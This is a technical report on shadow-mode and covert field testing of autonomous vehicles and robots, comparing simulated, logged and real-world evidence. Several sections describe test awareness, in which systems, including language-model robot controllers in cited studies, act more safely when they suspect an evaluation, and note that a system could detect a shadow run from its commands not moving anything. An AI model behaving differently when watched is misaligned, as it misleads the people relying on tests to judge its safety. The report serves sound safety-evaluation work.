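# Shadow-mode deployment and covert field testing of autonomous systems

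## What shadow mode and covert field testing are

Shadow mode and covert field testing are two ways to test an autonomous system, such as a robot or a driverless car, in the conditions where it will operate. In shadow mode, the system receives live inputs and makes decisions, which engineers record but don't carry out. In a covert field test, the system acts on its decisions, without any indication to the system or its operators that a test is under way. Engineers use these methods when they doubt results from simulators or announced trials.

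Suppose a company has built a delivery robot that carries groceries along pavements. Before its first outing, the company runs it through a thousand simulated emergencies, in which children run out from between parked cars and cyclists swerve across its path, and it stops in time in every one. This shows that the software issues a stop command when the simulator presents a danger. It is weaker evidence that the robot will stop in time on a real pavement on a wet evening, where its cameras may miss a dark coat and its wheels may slide on leaves. The software may also have been responding to something in the simulated scenes that has nothing to do with danger and that may be absent from a real pavement.

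Tests of an autonomous robot differ in whether its decisions take effect in the real world and whether anyone has announced the test.

| | Announced | Not announced |
|---|---|---|
| **The system does not act in the real world** | Simulation: artificial inputs, and actions that count only inside the model | Shadow mode: live inputs, and decisions that go only to a log |
| **The system acts in the real world** | Announced field trial: real streets, with the operators aware of the test | Covert field test: real streets, with no notice to the system or its operators |

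The columns are less clear-cut than the rows. The engineers who set up a shadow run know about it, and the driver often does too. Shadow mode is in the right column because the system itself gets no notice and its inputs are the ordinary ones. Even without notice, a system could in principle detect a shadow run from the fact that its commands never move anything. A covert field test can also contain clues, especially if the testers use a staged emergency, which only looks dangerous, such as a dummy on a string that slides into the robot's path.

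### Sensing, decision and actuation

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings, decides what to do and then does it. This last stage is called actuation, and it uses motors, brakes, valves or, in a system without moving parts, software commands. *EDGAR* (Karle, Betz and colleagues, 2023) describes one such machine, a Volkswagen van that the Technical University of Munich converted for research. Ten cameras, four laser scanners and six radars do most of the van's sensing. Onboard computers use the readings to decide what to do, then send electronic commands to the steering, throttle, brakes, gearbox and indicators.

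The van has a "measurement driving" mode, in which the sensors and computers run but an electronic break separates them from every actuator. The driving software can then run in what Karle and colleagues call "ghost mode", which is another name for shadow mode. The person at the wheel is the acting controller, this report's term for whoever or whatever controls the vehicle during a shadow run. Older software can also be the acting controller.

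Cutting the link to the actuators makes the test safe, but it also changes what the test can measure. The difference is clearest in comparison with an ordinary simulation. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) describes the simulation cycle. At each step, the simulator gives the system an observation, such as a front camera image, and the system returns control commands. The simulator applies them to the car, moves the other road users according to the test script, and produces the next observation from the result. If the delivery robot brakes late in simulation, it is nearer the child at the next step and has a harder problem to solve. Evaluation is called closed-loop when the system's actions change what it meets next.

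In a shadow run the loop is open. Write *s* for the state of the street, *a* for the decision of the system under test and *b* for the decision of the acting controller. The two cases are then

- closed loop: next *s* = *f*(*s*, *a*)
- shadow run: next *s* = *f*(*s*, *b*), while *a* goes into the log

where *f* stands for everything that physics and other people contribute. As long as *a* and *b* agree, the distinction hardly matters. Once they part, the sensors go on recording the situation that the acting controller created, and the system under test receives observations from a position it would no longer have occupied. Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, a doctoral thesis at Darmstadt, treats this as the first problem to solve. Wang lets a virtual car drive in parallel with the real one, converts the positions of detected objects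 into the virtual car's coordinates, and makes the lifetime of each virtual car a parameter of the method.

Some platforms use a simulator to close the loop again. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a test car that starts out driven by its own software. When the human safety operator takes over, the platform continues the drive in a virtual copy of the scene, with the same software in control. In one trial, the car was turning left across oncoming traffic at a T-junction. The operator slowed down and let the other car go first, at 19 km/h. In the simulation, the software turned first and braked less, and the oncoming car slowed to make room. *VP-AutoTest* classifies the case as an inappropriate human takeover. That classification depends on the simulated driver giving way, a choice the real driver never faced. A shadow log does not contain the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have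 happened if the system's decision had been carried out.

### Two reasons to distrust a simulated pass

The delivery robot's thousand passes in simulation could mislead its makers because the simulation differs from the real world. Rendered rain scatters light differently from real rain, and a modelled tyre grips differently from a worn one. Karle and colleagues found a significant inconsistency between virtual and real tests on the platforms available to them, because the two used different models of the vehicle. They addressed this with a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the van that reproduces its dynamics, sensors and internal network. *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, describes another approach called parallel testing, in which engineers keep updating a virtual proving ground and a real one from each other so that simulated results come closer to real performance.

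The passes could also mislead because the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Test awareness here means such recognition, whether or not the system states it. Researchers who study language models call it evaluation awareness. A system recognises a test, in this sense, if its behaviour depends on some feature that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. It need not aim to deceive its examiners, or have any aims at all.

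A system can behave differently under test because it was programmed to. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. People at the company had intentions, but the software only compared readings with a pattern. A system can also learn to behave differently under test, in which case nobody may be to blame. Suppose the robot's makers trained it in the same simulator that they later used to test it, and that every simulated child who was about to run out moved with the same stock animation. Training rewarded the robot for stopping, and the animation perfectly predicted when stopping would earn the reward. The network could learn to stop in response to the animation. It would then pass every simulated emergency but might roll on towards a real child, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to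 and reading the code would not reveal one.

These two explanations overlap, since a cue can identify a simulation only if the simulation differs from the world in some way. But they predict different things. Wet leaves make stopping harder, while the stock animation changes the vehicle's response without changing the difficulty of the task. An engineer can therefore hold the danger constant and vary the suspected cue, for instance by giving the simulated child a new gait at the same speed and distance. If the vehicle no longer stops, it passed the earlier tests at least partly because of the cue, which more accurate simulated rain would not have revealed.

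A shadow run replaces artificial inputs with real ones, which removes the simulator's sensing errors and most of its accidental cues. It doesn't test the brakes or the interaction effect, which is the change in what people and other machines do because the system acted. For example, a pedestrian cannot step aside for a robot whose actions are only logged. A covert field test covers both the brakes and the interaction effect, but it exposes pedestrians to whatever the robot does.

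### Where the methods and their names came from

The term "shadow mode" was in use in air traffic control by the early 1990s. *Center/TRACON Automation System* (Sanford, Harwood and colleagues, 1993) describes "shadow mode exercises" at two air traffic facilities in Denver. The exercises tested the Traffic Management Advisor, a tool that put arriving aircraft in order and scheduled their landings. One traffic manager used the tool to make decisions in parallel with the colleague who was actually managing the arrivals. The shadowing manager could consult every source of information in the unit except the operational traffic management system. One observer questioned the shadowing manager while another watched the working manager without interrupting.

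The first shadow runs in this record tested a person and a program together, whereas a shadow run on a car tests only the software. Their purpose was also broader than safety. Field testing normally came at the end of development, and Sanford and colleagues argued that this was too late to learn how people would use a tool among their other displays, phone calls and colleagues. The Denver team also faced a human version of test awareness, because the managers knew they were being watched. The team hid nothing and let the managers get used to them, spending several weeks in the control rooms watching and answering questions before collecting any data.

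Shadow-mode testing soon became a requirement for live use. *The Center-TRACON Automation System* (Denery and Erzberger, 1995) describes a related NASA tool that advised controllers on the final approach to the runway. NASA brought live radar data from Denver, and later from Dallas/Fort Worth, into its laboratory and used shadow-mode testing alongside simulation throughout development. It did not begin operational tests until it had fixed the design problems that simulation and shadow-mode testing revealed.

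EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air navigation safety, adopted a similar order. Kauppinen (2002), in *European Medium-Term Conflict Detection Field Trials*, places the shadow-mode trial after mathematical modelling and several scales of simulation, and before the operational trial. The tool being tested warned controllers when the predicted paths of two aircraft came too close. Kelly reported in *Flight International* that at Malmö in Sweden, a team of controllers with the tool used radar and flight data from the working system to shadow the team handling the same sector.

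The Rome trial that followed shows some of what live data can reveal. In 24.5 hours of shadow running, the tool flagged 356 conflicts and lesser risks, and 54 of the conflicts disappeared from the display within ten seconds. Controllers found that nuisance alerts sometimes limited the tool's benefits. Most of its limitations, including the effect of wind and the uncertainty of its predicted paths, emerged in a further stage that Kauppinen calls advanced shadow mode. Controllers were also less tolerant of faults at that stage. A simulator that supplies its own wind is unlikely to expose an error about wind. The trial team reported a higher workload than the operational team, but it had far less training on the new system than on the old one, so the comparison is weak evidence about the tool itself.

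The plainest definition of shadow mode in air traffic control comes from *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. It describes a plan for controllers at several centres to do all their normal work on a new system with live traffic. The only difference from real operations was that their clearances, the instructions that permit an aircraft to climb, turn or descend, would not reach the aircraft. The trial never took place, because the programme lacked the resources for both the demonstration and the development work it depended on, and ended the project in 2017. A European call text for such demonstrations, also on CORDIS, pairs shadow mode with "live trials", which reflects the same distinction between observing traffic and controlling it.

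Other fields adopted the arrangement under different names. Wang calls it silent testing when the shadow system is a virtual car that receives real sensor data and has no link to the real actuators. Hospitals run silent trials, in which diagnostic software processes current patients' data and clinicians do not see the output. Tesla has used "shadow mode" for software that runs unseen in its customers' cars. The practice is common in ordinary software too. *Shadow mode deployments* (2020) describes a company that wanted to send automated answers to customers but did not trust its classifiers, the programs that decided when an answer should go out. The company ran them on live messages, logged the results and sent nothing. Staff then checked a sample by hand. Within days the company knew the classifiers' precision (the share of the answers they would have sent that were right) and their recall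 (the share of the messages deserving an answer that they caught). An open loop is a minor limitation in a case like this, because one customer's message seldom depends on what another customer received. It is a greater limitation for a car, whose situation each second depends heavily on the second before.

Covert field testing has less direct precedents, such as mystery shopping and unannounced inspections, which examine how people and businesses ordinarily perform without giving them a reason to improve for the occasion. Engineering has no settled name for the method, so this report uses "covert field test" for any unannounced test in which the system is in control.

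"Shadow" has also had a nearly opposite meaning. DeKort (2019), in *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!*, argues against a practice in which a person in the driver's seat hands control to the system under test, which then steers and brakes in real traffic, to see how it performs. DeKort objects that the practice relies on the person reacting fast enough to prevent harm, and recommends simulation and systematic engineering instead. This is a serious objection to supervised public driving, which belongs in the table under announced field trials. It does not apply to shadow mode as defined here, because the system under test has no control for the observer to take back. The Munich van has a separate setting for each. In measurement driving, the software cannot operate the brakes. In autonomous mode, it controls steering and speed on public roads within set limits, and a safety driver can override it.

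## Deciding when a simulated pass is not enough

Whether a simulated pass is enough depends on the claim it has to support. When the delivery robot stops in a thousand simulated emergencies, its makers might conclude that it detects children correctly, that it makes sound decisions about them, that it rarely fails, that it stops before hitting anyone, or that it would behave well in a real emergency. A simulator gives good evidence for only some of these claims.

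*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, recommends first stating the claim and the exact system, tasks, surroundings and assumptions it covers. Evidence about one part of a system may not hold for the whole. For example, a robot with an accurate perception model can still react too late. The table below applies this approach to the four methods.

| Claim | Simulation | Shadow mode | Announced trial | Covert field test |
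|---|---|---|---|---|
| It perceives its surroundings correctly | Weak, because the sensor data are artificial | Strong, given an independent record of what was there | Strong for the scenes tried | Strong, but riskier than necessary |
| It makes sound decisions | Useful for trying many variations | Strong until its decisions part from the acting controller's | Strong, unless notice of the test changes them | Strong |
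| It rarely fails | Better for ranking systems than for estimating a rate | Gives a rate of bad decisions, but not of accidents | Usually too few runs | Usually too few runs |
| Its actions have good physical results | Only as good as the physical model | None | Strong | Strong |
| It behaves well in an emergency | Covers many cases, but the system may recognise them | Real emergencies are rare, and only the first decision counts | A failure is strong evidence, a pass weaker | Strongest, if the staging is convincing |

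Because of the risk to the public, a covert field test is hard to justify for a claim that a shadow run could settle.

### Perception and decisions

Simulation can make a system's perception look better or worse than it is. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares a small model car's drives around an indoor track with obstacles to the same drives in a virtual copy. On the harder course, software with separate programs for perception, planning and control failed in four of eight real runs and in none of eight simulated ones. Software that used a single neural network to turn camera images into driving commands failed in all five simulated runs and in none of the five real ones.

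To find the cause, the researchers gave the first version's planner the true positions of the obstacles, bypassing its perception program. The planner then completed all eight runs in both settings, so the real-world failures had come from perception. The researchers also added virtual obstacles to real sensor readings, which reproduced the four failures in eight runs. A shadow run also uses real sensor readings, so it could expose such errors without a crash, provided engineers know from another source where the obstacles were.

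Decisions are harder to test, because a system may decide differently when it has control. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) studied this in six vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Each of eleven laboratory and household tasks combined an innocent instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one, a person asks the robot to clear a chopping board by putting the knife away, but the only free space is a child's toy box. Alt presented the tasks in six settings, from a chat about an imagined robot to closed-loop control of a robot arm. The experiment included 11,480 episodes, counting harmless versions of the tasks and versions that offered a safe alternative.

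The models took the hazardous action in 14% of hazardous episodes in chat and 47% when they controlled the arm. Almost all of the increase came from the three open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate rose from 2% to 80%, and Kimi K3's from 12% to 80%. The three closed-weight models showed no measurable increase. A safe answer in chat was therefore poor evidence of safe control for some models and reasonable evidence for others. The chat results did not distinguish the two groups, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did as well in chat as the two GPT models.

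The models had flagged the hazard beforehand in 73% of unsafe episodes, so most of these were failures of decision rather than perception. In the knife task, the results depended heavily on the form of the test. Models put the knife in the toy box in 4 of 240 episodes when they gave a single answer or plan, and in 69 of 120 when they acted step by step and saw the results. Shadow mode and driving scores based on recorded data may miss similar failures, because neither lets a system see the results of its own actions.

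Alt also looked for test awareness in the episodes where the model's reasoning was visible. The model appeared to suspect a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of closed-loop ones. Each open-weight model acted unsafely less often when it suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of the suspicion, acted unsafely 24% of the time when it suspected a test and 39% of the time when it didn't. Alt concludes that if this holds more generally, simulated tests will underestimate how often robots act unsafely in use.

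Alt is cautious about the cause, noting that suspicion did not consistently change what a model did. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and then poured bleach into acid anyway. Alt's counts give another reason for caution, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a test most often in chat, where it was rarely unsafe anyway. If suspicion made no difference within any of the six settings, the mix of settings alone would still produce unsafe rates of about 28% with suspicion and 37% without, which is nearly two-thirds of the observed gap. The rest, just over a third, may be a real effect of suspicion.

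The arm in *SayDo* was simulated, so Alt's comparison of conversation with control doesn't show how the models would behave with a real robot. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested models on both a real two-armed robot and a simulated copy of it. They gave the models five unsafe instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. Six models that directed the position of the robot's grippers refused 19% of the time in simulation and in 18% of 612 real trials. Three models that controlled the joints directly refused 31% of the time in simulation and in 41% of 252 real trials.

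Simulation was a good guide to decisions in the first case and a rougher one in the second. Part of the difference came from GPT-6 Astra, which in half of its real trials refused to put a screwdriver in a toaster because it could not confirm that the toaster was unplugged and cool, a reason it never gave in simulation. Sun and colleagues warn that refusal may be less common outside an evaluation, and because the simulated and real trials were both tests, even close agreement between them can't rule that out.

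### How often it fails

A thousand simulated passes with no failures can show a low failure rate only for emergencies like those in the simulator. If the trials are independent, the highest failure rate *p* that remains plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies (1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, which gives a *p* of about 0.3%. More simulated runs without a failure would lower this figure but would not make it more relevant to a real pavement.

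*MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and physical runs of three robot control programs on matched tasks, which involved handling objects in clutter and opening a cabinet drawer. Each of the twelve combinations of program, task and condition had 30 simulated and 30 physical runs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulated and physical rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.88 for the rate of safe success, meaning that the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule, and 0.09 for the rate of safety violations.

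The simulator could therefore identify the better program but could not predict how often that program would do something unsafe. A company could use such a result to choose between two versions of its software, but would need more evidence to decide whether to release either. However, the physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones. A human operator judged the physical runs while software judged the simulated ones, so some of the mismatch in results may come from the scoring.

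The same experiments show why a pass needs a careful definition. In simulation, each trained program broke a safety rule in between 6% and 21% of its successful runs. Untrained programs looked safe in about 80% of runs, largely because they often touched nothing. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends defining success and safety violations separately and fixing the test conditions in advance.

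A shadow run tests the software on situations that arise on the street instead of those chosen for a simulator. It can be used to estimate how often the software makes bad decisions in ordinary use, but whether anyone gets hurt depends on the controller that is actually acting. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that even when the tested system is in control, a record without harm may reflect little exposure, cautious use or luck.

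### Physical results

The most direct measurement of what a simulated pass is worth comes from household lighting. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, ran matched trials in a smart-home simulator and on real devices. They call a simulated pass that turns into a real failure a "false clearance", and define false clearance risk as

- FCR = P(the real system fails | the simulated system passes)

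or the share of simulated passes that fail in reality. The calculation leaves out trials without a usable verdict from both sides, so that missing evidence does not count as agreement.

The simulator passed all 240 of the main light trials. A camera pointed at the real lights showed that in 42 of them the light was not yet in the right state when checked, a fraction of a second after the command. Typically, a lamp that had been told to switch off was still lit. Once the lights had settled, all 240 were correct, so the false clearance risk was 17.5% for the early check and zero for the late one. Such a brief delay hardly matters for a lamp, but a robot moving at two metres per second travels half a metre in a quarter of a second.

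Adding a second simulator did not help. Zhan and colleagues compared both simulators with 160 of the physical results, and the simulators never disagreed when both gave a verdict. Requiring a pass from both lowered the false clearance risk from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because the second simulator's clock was too coarse for the earliest checks and it gave no verdict on a quarter of the trials. Both simulators passed lights that the camera showed were in the wrong state. Agreement between simulators is weak evidence when they leave out the same physical process.

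Real measurements helped predict which simulated passes to distrust. The researchers recorded how often simulated passes failed in physical tests for each kind of check, then used those rates to forecast failures when a door sensor triggered a lamp, an arrangement they had not physically measured before. The forecasts beat a cruder baseline in all eleven sessions, but a simple table of each device's past delays did better than the forecasts in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting.

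The main results come from one home, mostly from lights, and none involve dangerous equipment. At two other sites with different devices, no simulated pass failed on either the device's reported state or the settled result, but the cameras there were too slow for the sub-second checks. The 17.5% is therefore not an estimate for smart homes in general, let alone for robots. Tests of other systems can still use the method of comparing each simulated pass with an independent physical measurement, made at the moment that matters.

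A robot can also learn the wrong behavior from errors in the simulator's physical model. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes a robot that learned in simulation to move a person from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, so the robot learned to push against it hard enough to tip over a real one. The developers fixed this by enlarging the chair's virtual outline, which kept the real robot from touching the chair. A shadow run would have recorded the robot's commands but not their effect on the chair.

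Shadow mode can, however, measure how long a decision takes. In the common simulation protocols that *OpenRUA* (2026) follows, the simulated world pauses while the model computes its decision, so a model that needed ten seconds to detect a child could still pass. In a shadow run, traffic keeps moving during that time, and the log records when the model would have issued the stop command.

### Conduct in an emergency

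Emergencies combine all of these difficulties, and testers observe them least often. A shadow run may last for months without a child running into the road. When one does, the log is informative about the shadow system only until the acting controller responds.

Some emergency behaviour does carry over from simulation. In *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026), researchers trained a simulated robot with legs and wheels to retreat when the ground gave way, then tested the real robot on four kinds of staged collapse without further training. It escaped more than 80% of the time on average in three of them, and did worst when the surface slipped. The task involved no people, so the simulator did not have to represent how anyone would look or react.

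*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models as controllers of robot arms on 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. Some tasks included a sudden hazard, such as a cat jumping into the basket where the robot is about to drop a dumbbell. This is the closest available comparison of the same models in simulated and real emergencies. Without added safeguards, GPT-6 Astra caused or risked harm in 11% of simulated runs and 2 of 13 physical ones, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 18% and 5 of 13.

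The physical sample is too small to show whether these differences are real. Two harmful runs in 13 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 45%. Only two of the physical tasks involved a sudden hazard, and each model attempted each task once per configuration.

Zhu and colleagues also found a difference in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined simulated tasks that involved people. On the physical robot, they and two other models were given two such tasks, moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. None of the four safely completed either task, and in many runs the required movement never began. The models may have treated the simulated people as unreal, but the experiment did not separate this from other differences between the scenes. If they did, this form of test awareness would make a robot seem more likely to attempt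 tasks involving people in simulation than it would be in use.

An announced trial tests the system outside the simulator, but still with notice, and it provides the strongest evidence when the system fails. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a closed-road trial in which testers limited the vehicle's speed and staged each of two emergencies 15 times. The vehicle reacted too late in 11 of the 15 tests with a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle. In 9 of the 15 left-turn tests, it did not change course to avoid an accelerating scooter. These failures are hard to dismiss because the lower speed should have made the tests easier. For the same reason, 15 passes would have been much weaker evidence about how the vehicle would perform on an ordinary road at ordinary speed.

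Making a staged emergency safe can also make it easier to recognise. For its physical trials of dangerous instructions, *HazardArena* (2026) describes using a soft mannequin as the baby, an unlit cigarette and an unplugged power strip, with a supervisor beside an emergency stop. These props kept the features the researchers expected the robot's software to respond to. But a system that could tell a mannequin from a child might behave differently towards each, even if nobody had told it about the test.

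## Setting up a shadow run on a vehicle or robot

A shadow run uses events that happen on the street, so it needs no mannequins or other props, but it does need extra hardware and software. A mistake in either can distort the results or let the system under test move the vehicle or robot. Suppose the delivery robot's makers want to shadow-test new driving software while the old software drives. They have to copy the sensor data to the new software, give it a computer to run on, disconnect its outputs and check that nothing it sends can move the robot. They also have to synchronise the clocks, keep the last few seconds of data in memory and decide which moments to save.

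### Copying the sensor data

The new software should receive the same data as the old software without slowing the old software down. If copying the images overloads the robot's internal network, the old software may get its images late, which would make the robot less safe. The makers can check for this by timing the old software's reactions with the copying switched on and off.

*A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a way to share sensor data through a computer's memory. Each sensor has its own region of memory with room for two frames, where a frame is one camera image or one laser scan. New data go into the spare half, which becomes the current one only when the frame is complete. This prevents a program from reading the top of one image and the bottom of the next, although a very slow program could still mix frames if new data reached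 the half it was reading. To detect this, the program can compare that half's frame number before and after reading, and discard the frame if the number has changed.

Frame numbers also show when frames have been dropped. If the log jumps from frame 812 to frame 815, two are missing. Dropped frames can be hard to spot in the images, because if the software keeps reusing its last good frame, the images look normal until something moves. At 50 frames per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) covers 40 cm for every frame dropped.

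At 20 m/s, a frame that arrives a tenth of a second late makes the software brake two metres further on, which looks like slow decision-making in the log. Engineers can tell late frames from slow decisions by recording when the sensor captured each frame, when the frame reached the software and when the software made its decision.

The sensors may also be in the wrong place for the new software, because they were positioned for a different controller. On the Munich research van, Karle and colleagues found that the vehicle's height forced a trade-off between seeing the ground nearby and seeing far ahead. They simulated several arrangements of laser scanners before choosing one with four scanners. If the delivery robot's new software was designed for a wider view than the old cameras provide, it will make mistakes in the shadow run that it might not make with suitable cameras. Such mistakes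 tend to cluster in one part of the view. If the software misses dogs only when they are close to the left wheel, the cameras probably have a blind spot there, because software that is bad at recognising dogs would miss them in every direction.

### Running the software and disconnecting it

Running the new software on a separate computer keeps it from competing with the old software for processing time, but a second computer needs power and cooling. The Munich van can supply about 1.5 kW continuously for its added computers and sensors, and a delivery robot has far less to spare. If the computer overheats and slows down, logged decision times will rise over the course of a run. A computer faster than the one planned for the finished product will make the software seem to react sooner than it will in use.

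The new software may also need information that the sensors don't provide. In *Automated Driving in Silent-Mode (AUSM)*, a project at THI, a university of applied sciences in Ingolstadt, a planning program computes a path for the test car while a person drives it. The planner uses a detailed map of connected road segments and fixed surroundings. An error in such a map would produce a disagreement (a decision that differs from the acting controller's by more than a set margin) every time the car passed the same spot.

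Engineers can disconnect the outputs physically, as the Munich team did with an electronic break, or in software, by sending commands to a log instead of the actuators. The software method is cheaper for a large fleet because nobody has to rewire anything, but a faulty update or a wrong setting could reconnect the outputs. Either way, the engineers need a complete list of outputs. Besides steering and brakes, the Munich van has a radio for exchanging messages with other vehicles and roadside equipment. A delivery robot whose wheel commands went only to a log would still affect its surroundings if it flashed a light at a pedestrian or asked a building to open its door.

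Ordinary driving is a poor test of whether the outputs are disconnected. If the old and new software both brake for a child, the robot slows down whether or not the new software's command reached the brakes. The makers should have the new software send commands that the old software would never give, such as full steering lock with the robot on a stand, and measure whether the wheels move with an independent sensor. They should also reconnect the outputs once, in safe conditions, to confirm that the sensor detects movement. Restarts, power cuts and software updates can all change the connections, so the makers should include restarts and power cuts in the test and repeat it after each update.

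Disconnecting the outputs can also make the software malfunction. Many controllers strengthen their correction the longer an error persists. If the new software tries to slow the robot to 1 m/s while the old software continues at 1.5 m/s, the new software measures no change in speed and keeps increasing its braking command. Engineers call this integral windup, and it appears in the log as a command that keeps growing while the scene stays the same. The software might also diagnose a brake failure and switch to an emergency mode, which would make the rest of the run useless. The system could in principle detect that it is in shadow mode from the same mismatch between its commands and the robot's measured motion.

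Some setups are only partly disconnected from the vehicle's controls. *Validation of vehicles with automated features through the detection of behavioral differences* (2023) presents a "Shadow System" that records a human driver's commands separately from the machine's, so that engineers can compare how each would steer in the same situation. The driver can also take control at any time, which suggests that some of the machine's commands can reach the car.

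### Clocks, memory and triggers

Comparing two sets of commands requires clocks that agree. Karle and colleagues required every sensor on the van to support the Precision Time Protocol, which sets all the clocks on a network by one master clock. The master sends a message at time *t*₁, and the sensor receives it at *t*₂ by its own clock. The sensor replies at *t*₃ by its own clock, and the master receives the reply at *t*₄. The sensor's clock is then ahead by

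- offset = [(*t*₂ − *t*₁) − (*t*₄ − *t*₃)] / 2

If the outward trip appears to take 7 milliseconds and the return trip −5 milliseconds, the sensor's clock is 6 milliseconds fast and each trip really takes 1 millisecond. This calculation is correct only if messages take equally long in both directions, which may not be true on a congested network.

When a vehicle is moving at 20 m/s, a clock error of 50 milliseconds shifts objects by a metre, so a camera and a laser scanner may place the same parked car in two positions. The gap shrinks as the vehicle slows and disappears when it stops. A gap that remains at a standstill suggests a misaligned sensor.

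The sensors produce too much data to store in full. Eight of the Munich van's ten cameras can each take 50 images per second at 1920 by 1200 pixels. At one byte per pixel, they produce about 0.9 gigabytes per second, or 3.3 terabytes per hour, before counting any other sensor. Engineers therefore use a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new data continually overwrite the oldest. Thirty seconds of images from those eight cameras take up about 28 gigabytes. When something of interest happens, the software copies the buffer's contents to permanent storage, along with the next few seconds of data.

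A ring buffer must be long enough to hold both an event and its cause. If a cyclist swerved eight seconds before the disagreement and the buffer holds five seconds, the saved clip will begin with the cyclist already in the road. If a second event occurs while the software is still saving the first, the new data may overwrite part of the first recording unless there is spare memory.

A trigger is the rule for when to save data. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) describes a design in which a language model writes each trigger as a small configuration file. One component on the vehicle supplies the signals the trigger needs, a second checks whether the trigger's condition is true, and a third supervises all the triggers. The system checks a condition only when relevant new data have arrived and the trigger's next scheduled check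 is due. This saves computing power, but a trigger checked twice a second could miss a brake command that lasted a fifth of a second, unless its condition also covered the time since the last check.

Engineers can base a trigger on disagreement or on danger, which they can measure in several ways. *Microscopic and Macroscopic Risk Metrics for the Safety Validation of Automated Driving* (Junietz, 2019), a doctoral thesis at Darmstadt, reviews the common measures. The best known is time to collision, usually the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed of approach. Junietz points out that it doesn't measure how hard the collision would be to avoid. A car 22.5 metres from a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s and a robot 7.5 metres away at 5 m/s both have 1.5 seconds left, but the car has to brake at 5 m/s² to stop in time and the robot at only 1.7 m/s².

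Required braking is therefore a better measure of difficulty, but it applies only when the vehicle would hit something if it kept its current speed and course. A trigger based on it would not fire if the vehicle was going to miss a cyclist by ten centimetres. Hard braking by the real vehicle could also serve as a trigger and needs only basic sensors, though it depends partly on the driver's style.

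If both controllers overlook a danger, there will be no disagreement or hard braking to reveal it. To look for such cases, the makers can also save clips at random times and have people review them.

### The Darmstadt method

Wang runs a virtual car beside the real one as part of a method developed at Darmstadt called Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO). The virtual car starts with the real car's position and speed, and then the software under test controls it.

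Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a van parked partly on the kerb 80 metres ahead. The driver sees there is room to pass and keeps going. The software under test doesn't detect the room and brakes the virtual car at 5 m/s².

| Time since the virtual car braked | Real car to van | Virtual car to van | Difference in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 80 m | 80 m | 0 m/s |
| 1 s | 60 m | 62.5 m | 5 m/s |
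| 2 s | 40 m | 50 m | 10 m/s |
| 3 s | 20 m | 42.5 m | 15 m/s |

After three seconds the two cars are 22.5 metres apart. The real sensors measure the van at 20 metres, and if the software received that figure unchanged, it would brake as if the van were much closer to the virtual car than it is. Wang therefore converts the measurements to the virtual car's position, here by adding 22.5 metres. The software also needs the virtual car's speed, which is 5 m/s by then.

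The conversion cannot correct for what the real sensors could detect from their own position. By the third second, the real car is close enough to detect a child standing behind the van. The software would receive that detection too, although the van might still have blocked the view from a car 22.5 metres further back. The software could then appear to react in good time to a child it would not yet have detected.

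Other road users also respond to the real car and ignore the virtual one. If a second car is following 20 metres behind at the same speed, its driver has no reason to slow down, so it runs into the back of the virtual car after about 2.8 seconds. Had the virtual car been real, the driver behind would probably have braked. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021) describes the same weakness, in which another vehicle's failure to react causes a virtual collision and the method wrongly classifies the software's decision as dangerous. Someone then has to remove such cases by hand.

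Wang limits these errors by giving each virtual car a fixed lifetime, after which a new one starts from the real car's current state. If the engineers will tolerate a separation *D*, and the two cars' accelerations differ by *a*, the longest acceptable lifetime is

- *T* = √(2*D*/*a*)

With a tolerance of 10 metres and an acceleration difference of 5 m/s², the virtual car's lifetime is two seconds, which is short enough to avoid the false collision with the car behind. But the virtual car is still moving at 10 m/s when its lifetime ends, so the test doesn't show where it would have stopped. A longer lifetime would show more of the decision's consequences but make the surroundings less realistic.

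Wang's other main parameter is the birth cycle, which sets how often a new virtual car starts. If each car ran for three seconds and the next started only when it ended, an emergency near the end of a run would leave almost no time to observe the response. Starting a new car every second would avoid this but require running three at once.

Weber and colleagues describe four stages for deciding which moments to keep. The first compares the software's intended path with the path the car actually took and passes on any case where they differ by more than a threshold. The second checks, during the drive or afterwards, whether a perception error caused the difference. The third measures how dangerous the situation was, and the fourth saves the cases that remain. Because the comparison comes first, a dangerous decision is never examined if it closely matches what the driver did.

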